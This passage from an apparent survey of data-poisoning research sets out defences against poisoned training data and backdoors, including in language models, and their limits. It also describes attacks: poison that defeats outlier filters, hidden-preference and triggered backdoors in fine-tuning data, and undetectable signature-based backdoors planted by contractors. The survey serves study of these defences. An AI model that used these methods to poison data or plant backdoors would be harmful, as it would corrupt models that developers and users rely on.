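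This objection doesn't apply to a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. The classifier sorted answers into five classes, clean or aimed at one of four targets, and was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Deleting the answers it flagged stopped the attack for Stalin but left success rates of 34 to 56 per cent for the other three targets. Any one answer seems to contain too little evidence for reliable detection, but a model trained on thousands of them can learn what they have in common.

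The attacker also needs far more control than in most backdoor attacks. In the main experiments, the attacker wrote every answer in the dataset. When the researchers added clean answers, success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. This fits the earlier explanation that clean data can dilute poison that has no rare trigger. The realistic attacker is therefore someone who supplies whole datasets or owns a model that other developers use to generate them.

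A defender can still test the finished model by asking it directly about its loyalties and favourites. When the researchers did this, a judge noticed something odd in every model whose hidden preference needed no trigger, but also in 30 per cent of clean controls. The questions worked much less well on models whose preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Removing poison from images

Artists poison images to discourage developers from training on their work. Nightshade, which University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, works much like feature collision. It slightly alters a picture of a dog, for example, so that an image generator represents it internally as a cat, while the caption still reads "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

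LightShed (Foerster et al., 2025) detects such alterations and removes them before training. Anyone can run Nightshade, so a developer can make many pairs of original and altered pictures and train a network on them to isolate the added pattern. The network then subtracts that pattern from new pictures. Altered pictures are easier to detect than hidden preferences in text because each picture contains a pattern strong enough to detect on its own.

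An artist can switch to a new tool for future work, but can't change copies that a developer has already downloaded. The developer can keep those copies until someone finds a way to remove the protection, so it has to withstand methods invented after the artist publishes the picture.

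## What defences can guarantee, and what they assume

LightShed depends on access to Nightshade, the tool that makes the poison. Other defences depend on a clean reference dataset, on control of the training run, or on a guess about what the trigger looks like. Each defence therefore has its own threat model, and may be useless to a developer whose situation doesn't match it.

### What the defender needs

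Cinà and colleagues' survey records the requirements of each defence it covers, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) sorts backdoor defences by the stage at which they act. The table combines the two.

| Defence | What the defender needs | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before training | The training data, sometimes also clean validation data | Poison looks different from other data |
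| Changing how the model trains | Control of the training algorithm and the model's parameters | Training can limit the influence of poisoned examples |
| Inspecting or repairing the trained model | The model itself | The backdoor leaves traces that the defender can find or erase |
| Checking inputs during use | Every input the model receives | Triggered inputs behave oddly, or processing breaks the trigger |

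A company that outsources training can't change the algorithm. It can filter its data first, but a dishonest contractor can add poison afterwards.

Taken as a whole, poison must differ from ordinary data to have any effect, which is the usual argument for filtering, but individual examples need not differ. In the classifier based on class means, the 22 correctly labelled poison points all lay within the normal range, and the answers that carried hidden preferences looked harmless one at a time.

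In 2022, Cinà and colleagues listed three kinds of attack that no filtering defence had yet stopped: optimised indiscriminate attacks with correct labels, backdoors with meaningful triggers such as a smile, and backdoors with optimised triggers. Researchers have since made progress against optimised triggers. HARVEY, a defence by Zhao and Wressnegger, removes poisoned images without a clean reference set, and was tested on six attacks, including one that trains a network to generate the triggers.

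HARVEY relies on the observation that models usually learn a backdoor faster than they learn ordinary images. It works in four stages:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the data and set aside the half that it fits best. This half contains most of the poison.
2. Train a new model on the suspicious images and make it unlearn the others. Sort the data again with this model and repeat. After about ten rounds, the model knows the backdoor well and little else. An image counts as suspicious if the model gives its label a probability above one half.
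3. Rescue honest images of the target class, which the last model also flags, by sorting the suspicious images with the model from the first round.
4. Train the final model on everything that now looks clean.

Zhao and Wressnegger report attack success rates below 2 per cent across several datasets and network designs. In most tests they poisoned 10 per cent of the images, which is 5,000 images in CIFAR-10, but Turner and colleagues' backdoor worked with 75 mislabelled images. A model might not learn a group that small faster than the rest of the images.

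The indiscriminate attacks on the list are harder to filter out. Those by Feng et al. and Fowl et al. alter almost every image, so deleting the poisoned images would leave almost nothing to train on.

### Removing outliers

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore tried to put an upper limit on the damage any attack could do to a defender who first deletes outliers and then trains a simple classifier. They studied a sphere filter, which deletes examples too far from the mean of their class, and a slab filter, which measures that distance only along the line joining the two class means.

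Their limit follows from a short argument. Let ε be the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the poison that passes the filter, so its total is no higher than that of any other model θ. Loss is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than that total. Hence, for every θ,

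clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × the largest loss of θ on any example the filter accepts

Here "clean loss" means the average loss over the clean examples. Suppose the defender finds a θ with a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 on any acceptable example. If ε is 0.03, the trained model's clean loss is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. The researchers used the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the model misclassifies at most 11 per cent of the clean examples.

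The researchers found a good θ by repeatedly picking the acceptable example on which the current model did worst and adjusting the model to fit it better. The examples they picked form an attack, and the gap between its damage and the limit shows how far the limit could be from the true worst case.

The limit is guaranteed only if error on new inputs is close to error on the clean training data and the filter keeps the clean examples that matter. It applies to average error, not to the error on any particular input.

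The filter protected some datasets much better than others. The researchers first gave the defender the true class means. With poison equal to 30 per cent of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 per cent on handwritten 1s and 7s or on pictures of dogs and fish. The proven limits were 7 per cent for the digits and 10 per cent for the pictures. On IMDB film reviews, poison equal to 3 per cent of the clean data raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Reviews have many features, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker can do more damage with poison that doesn't look unusual.

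#### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the true class means from data that may contain poison. The classifier with A at 0, 1 and 2 and B at 8, 9 and 10 shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the attacker again needs a threshold above 7, and the filter keeps only examples within 2 of their class mean.

If the filter uses the true means, 1 and 9, the attacker can place A examples no higher than 3 and B examples no higher than 11. The class means then stay below 3 and 11, so the threshold stays below 7 no matter how many examples the attacker adds.

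If the filter uses means estimated from all the data, five points at 6 with the label A are enough to defeat it. They raise the mean of A to 33/8 = 4.125. The false points lie within 2 of this mean but the honest ones do not, so the filter deletes the honest examples of A and keeps the poison. The mean of A then becomes 6, and the threshold becomes 7.5.

Steinhardt and colleagues saw the same weakness on the handwritten digits. When the poison was at most 5 per cent of the clean data, they could still prove that the filter worked. At 30 per cent, an attack that shifted the estimated means raised the error to 40 per cent, above the 7 per cent limit for a defender who knows the true means.

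#### Attacks designed around the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that bypass a wide range of filters, including those based on nearest neighbours, training loss and singular-value decomposition (which finds the main directions in which data varies). The attacks place poisoned examples close together, so that each looks normal beside its neighbours, and use only examples expected to pass the filter. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent, and the error on the IMDB sentiment dataset from 12 to 29 per cent.

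Many earlier attacks failed against the same filters because their designers hadn't tried to evade filtering. Outlier removal is therefore still useful against attackers who don't plan for it. But tests with existing attacks are weak evidence of what an attacker who knows the defence can do, and the later result on IMDB is six points worse than the 2017 result.

### Voting among separately trained models

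*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence, DPA, that does not need to recognise poisoned data. DPA takes a vote among k models trained on separate parts of the data, like Blum and colleagues' learner for attackers with a limited budget.

A fixed rule assigns each example to a model using only the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k, the number of models. If the assignment depended on an example's position in the dataset, one inserted example could move all the later ones to different models. Training must also give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort each model's data and fix its random seed.

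An added or removed example then affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, an attacker who adds or removes r examples leaves a lead of at least

n₁ − n₂ − 2r

A lead of 50 votes withstands 24 changes, because the lead is still at least two votes afterwards. A 25th change could produce a tie. DPA gives ties to the class that comes first in a fixed order, so the certificate is 25 changes if the leading class comes before its rivals in that order and 24 otherwise. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one model's data and may add the new one to another's.

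A developer can compute the certificate from training data that is already poisoned. It guarantees that any training set differing from this one by at most r examples would lead to the same prediction, and the clean data may be one of those sets. If r is 24 and at most 24 examples were inserted, the model would have made the same prediction without them. That prediction can still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

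*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger alone doesn't make models trained on clean data misclassify the input. Suppose an ensemble of such models correctly classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it, with a lead of 50 votes. An attacker with 24 poisoned examples can't make the ensemble misclassify that sign.

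#### What the guarantee costs

Using more models allows a larger lead in votes, but each model gets less data. The table shows this trade-off, and its last column gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified. In the version for label flips, the attacker can't change the images, so every model can learn from all of them without using their labels. Each flip changes only one vote.

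| Data | Attacker's changes | Models | Labelled examples per model | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Added or removed images | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| | | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | – |
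| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 50 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 25 |
| | | 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 |

On CIFAR-10, a guarantee against nine added images covers poisoning of less than 0.02 per cent of the training set. That is enough for an attack with a single poisoned image but not for a backdoor with 75. Accuracy also falls to 70 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18.

The label-flip result is much closer to the size of a real attack. In its strongest setting with the striped trigger, FLIP rarely worked with 150 flipped labels but usually did with 500, and a certificate for 392 flips covers much of that range. But Levine and Feizi computed the certificate for ordinary test images, and the vote lead it depends on could be smaller on images with a trigger. The guarantee also assumes that the defender can trust the images themselves.

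*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each example to several models in a planned way. This gives each model more data, but each poisoned example can affect more models. The paper reports better guarantees than DPA's.

No voting method of this kind can protect against an attacker who slightly alters every example, because the changes reach every model. Levine and Feizi mention a method by Weber and colleagues that guarantees predictions against small changes spread over the whole training set. With a training set of 13,007 handwritten digits, it could guarantee a prediction only if the changes to all the images added up to no more than two pixels.

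#### What 250 documents would require

To certify an output against 250 poisoned documents, DPA needs a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. With exactly 500, all of them must agree and the tie rule must favour their choice. If only 80 per cent agree and the rest all vote for the same alternative, the lead is 60 per cent of the votes, so the developer needs 834 models.

Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the gibberish experiment among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this suits a model of 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in the experiment. Training all 500 would take less computation than training the largest model, but they would write far worse text, and voting would not give them abilities that none of them has.

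Generating text also requires many votes. If the models vote on each token, the certificate for a 100-token answer is only as strong as the closest of its 100 votes. Many of these votes would be close even without an attack, because different models often continue a sentence in different but equally good ways.

A developer could make the guarantee more useful by assigning whole websites, rather than single documents, to models. The certificate would then count poisoned websites, and an attacker who bought one domain with thousands of pages would change only one vote. This approach would help less against someone who posts comments on hundreds of sites.

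Voting looks more practical for fine-tuning. The developer could take one trusted pretrained model and train many small sets of added parameters, each on a different part of the fine-tuning data. With 100,000 examples and 250 models, each model trains on 400 examples. To withstand the 90 poisoned examples that were enough for a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 180 votes. Voting would not protect against poison in the pretraining data, because all 250 models share the same base.

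### How much poison any defence could tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on defences against targeted attacks. Let N be the size of the training set and n the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify a given input correctly. The conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples, up to a constant factor.

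A defence can get close to that number by partitioning the data into N/n parts of n examples each, training a model on each part, and having the models vote. Most of the models classify the input correctly, so an attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of them to change the vote. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the best possible learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

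A memorisation task shows why no defence should do much better. Suppose only copies of an input reveal its label, and one example in n is such a copy. A learner needs about n examples to see the input once, and N examples contain about N/n copies. If an attacker adds the same number of copies with another label, the learner can't tell which label is correct, as in Kearns and Li's proof. Researchers have proved the conjecture for memorisation and one other task, but not in general.

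*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns against applying the conjecture to indiscriminate attacks. The same poisoned examples may not change the predictions for many inputs at once, so adding up the damage to each input separately overstates the threat. DPA's certified accuracy is also conservative, because it assumes the attacker can choose new poison for every test image.

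The conjecture suggests that more clean data should help the defender, because N/n grows with N. Souly and colleagues found no such benefit in language models, where about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack at every corpus size tested. Both can be true, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and the experiment used ordinary training. The constant number would then result from how developers train models today. A method that made better use of the clean data might force the attacker to add more poison as the corpus grows, but for language models n may be so large that even the best defence could tolerate only a little poison.

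### Certifying an ordinary training run

DPA replaces one model with hundreds. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses the training of a single neural network. It assumes that the attacker controls up to a given number of examples in each batch. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, and the true value stays between them whichever examples the attacker chooses. The two limits start out equal. For each batch, the method calculates the smallest and largest update the attacker could cause and moves the limits accordingly. A prediction is certified if every set of parameters within the final limits gives the same answer.

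These limits widen quickly. Suppose a model has one parameter m, and each step replaces m with m − 0.1(m − c), which moves it a tenth of the way towards c. If poison has pushed m off course, later clean steps reduce the error by 10 per cent each. The method can't make use of this, because it combines the upper limit for m with the update calculated at the lower limit:

new upper limit = upper limit − 0.1(lower limit − c)

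new lower limit = lower limit − 0.1(upper limit − c)

The gap between the limits therefore grows by 10 per cent at every step. After 50 clean steps, an actual error shrinks to about 0.5 per cent of its original size, while the calculated range becomes 117 times wider. The method also assumes the worst poisoned examples for each parameter separately, although no single set could be the worst for all of them at once.

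Sosnin and colleagues therefore need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Their basic network for predicting household power use had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and trained on batches of 10,000 examples. Wider networks, deeper networks and higher learning rates all weakened the guarantee.

Fine-tuning only the last layers of a small network gave more useful results. The network classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal, and the attacker could falsify labels for one disease. Each batch of 6,000 scans contained 3,000 of that disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were false. Because the limit on false labels applies to each batch, the guarantee also covers any smaller total spread over the whole dataset.

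In a comparison on label flips in MNIST, the method never matched DPA, but it has two practical advantages. It analyses one model, usually in less than twice the normal training time, whereas DPA used 3,000 models. It can also cover an attacker who makes a small change to every example. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer has to limit each example's influence on an update, which changes the training method.

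#### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* avoids loose bounds by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also calculates an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. If an attack reaches that limit, it is provably the worst possible.

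The method is limited to small problems. Its models have a single linear layer and train on 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial set of 100 points, the solver could identify the worst label-flip attack and prove it was the worst within an hour only for up to five flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For six or more flips, the solver still gives a valid limit on the damage, but that limit may be too pessimistic. Earlier methods that track ranges of parameters, including the one by Sosnin and colleagues, could not guarantee any accuracy on these small datasets.

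The proof applies to one random seed, so the starting parameters and the order of the examples must stay the same. Each poisoned example must also occupy the same position as the one it replaces. A developer can meet the seed condition by certifying the training run they actually use. But an inserted web page might shift all the later examples into different batches, which the certificate doesn't cover.

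The exact method can also reveal attacks that researchers might not think of. On a medical dataset of 320 patients, the attacker could change 50 outcome values by a limited amount. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down, so the model never settled.

#### How many labels to flip one prediction?

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives one chosen input the label the attacker wants. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to solve it exactly. They therefore calculate a range for this number.

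The upper bound on how many labels an attacker needs to change comes from adding so many copies of the chosen input, with the desired label, that training almost has to fit them. An attacker could change exactly the original labels that the resulting classifier gets wrong, so their number is the upper bound. The lower bound comes from splitting the data into small parts, finding the exact minimum number of label changes for each part, and adding up these minimums.

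The range was often wide. In a set of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, the upper end averaged about 11 labels, though it was only two for one of the 0s. In a set of 80,136 census records, it averaged 2,542. The lower end averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets, which guarantees almost nothing.

Even if the lower end of the range were high, it would not protect an ordinary classifier, because the definition requires a classifier that fits every label. Suppose the best linear classifier gets 1,000 of 10,000 honest labels wrong. The definition would then require an attacker to change about 1,000 labels, even if the classifier already gives the chosen input the answer the attacker wants. In practice, changing one label might be enough if the input lies close to the classifier's boundary.

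The upper end can mislead in the other direction. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels they had found and retrained the classifier, it gave the desired answer for only 17 per cent of the handwritten digits and 33 per cent of the census records. Some classifier that fits the changed labels gives that answer, but ordinary training often finds a different classifier.

### What no defence can do

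Some attacks target a group of inputs, such as the records of people of one age and occupation. Cinà and colleagues report that Jagielski and colleagues selected such groups by matching or clustering features, then flipped their labels or optimised the poison, and that success varied between groups. Jagielski's team proved that, under certain assumptions about the learner, no defence can stop such an attack.

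As in Kearns and Li's proof, the attacker only has to match the honest evidence. For a group of 50 among 10,000 training examples, that takes 50 poisoned examples. If other groups provide no information about the correct label, a filter cannot distinguish the honest half from the poisoned half, so the defender needs information from outside the dataset, such as a trusted person's check of some of those labels. The proof's assumptions fail when other groups are informative, and a defence may then be possible.

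When training is outsourced, a customer may be unable to find a backdoor by querying the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor based on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest contractor adds a signature check to the model, so that only inputs with a valid signature in some barely visible detail trigger the backdoor. A customer who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find such an input, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

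"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for one simple type of model, a contractor hired to do the training can plant a backdoor that the customer can't detect even by reading all the parameters. The contractor trains correctly on the customer's clean data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. Filters and certificates for training data don't help, because the data contains no poison. The proof doesn't show that an outsider who can only add training examples could do the same, and it doesn't rule out removing the backdoor without detecting it, for instance by training the model further.
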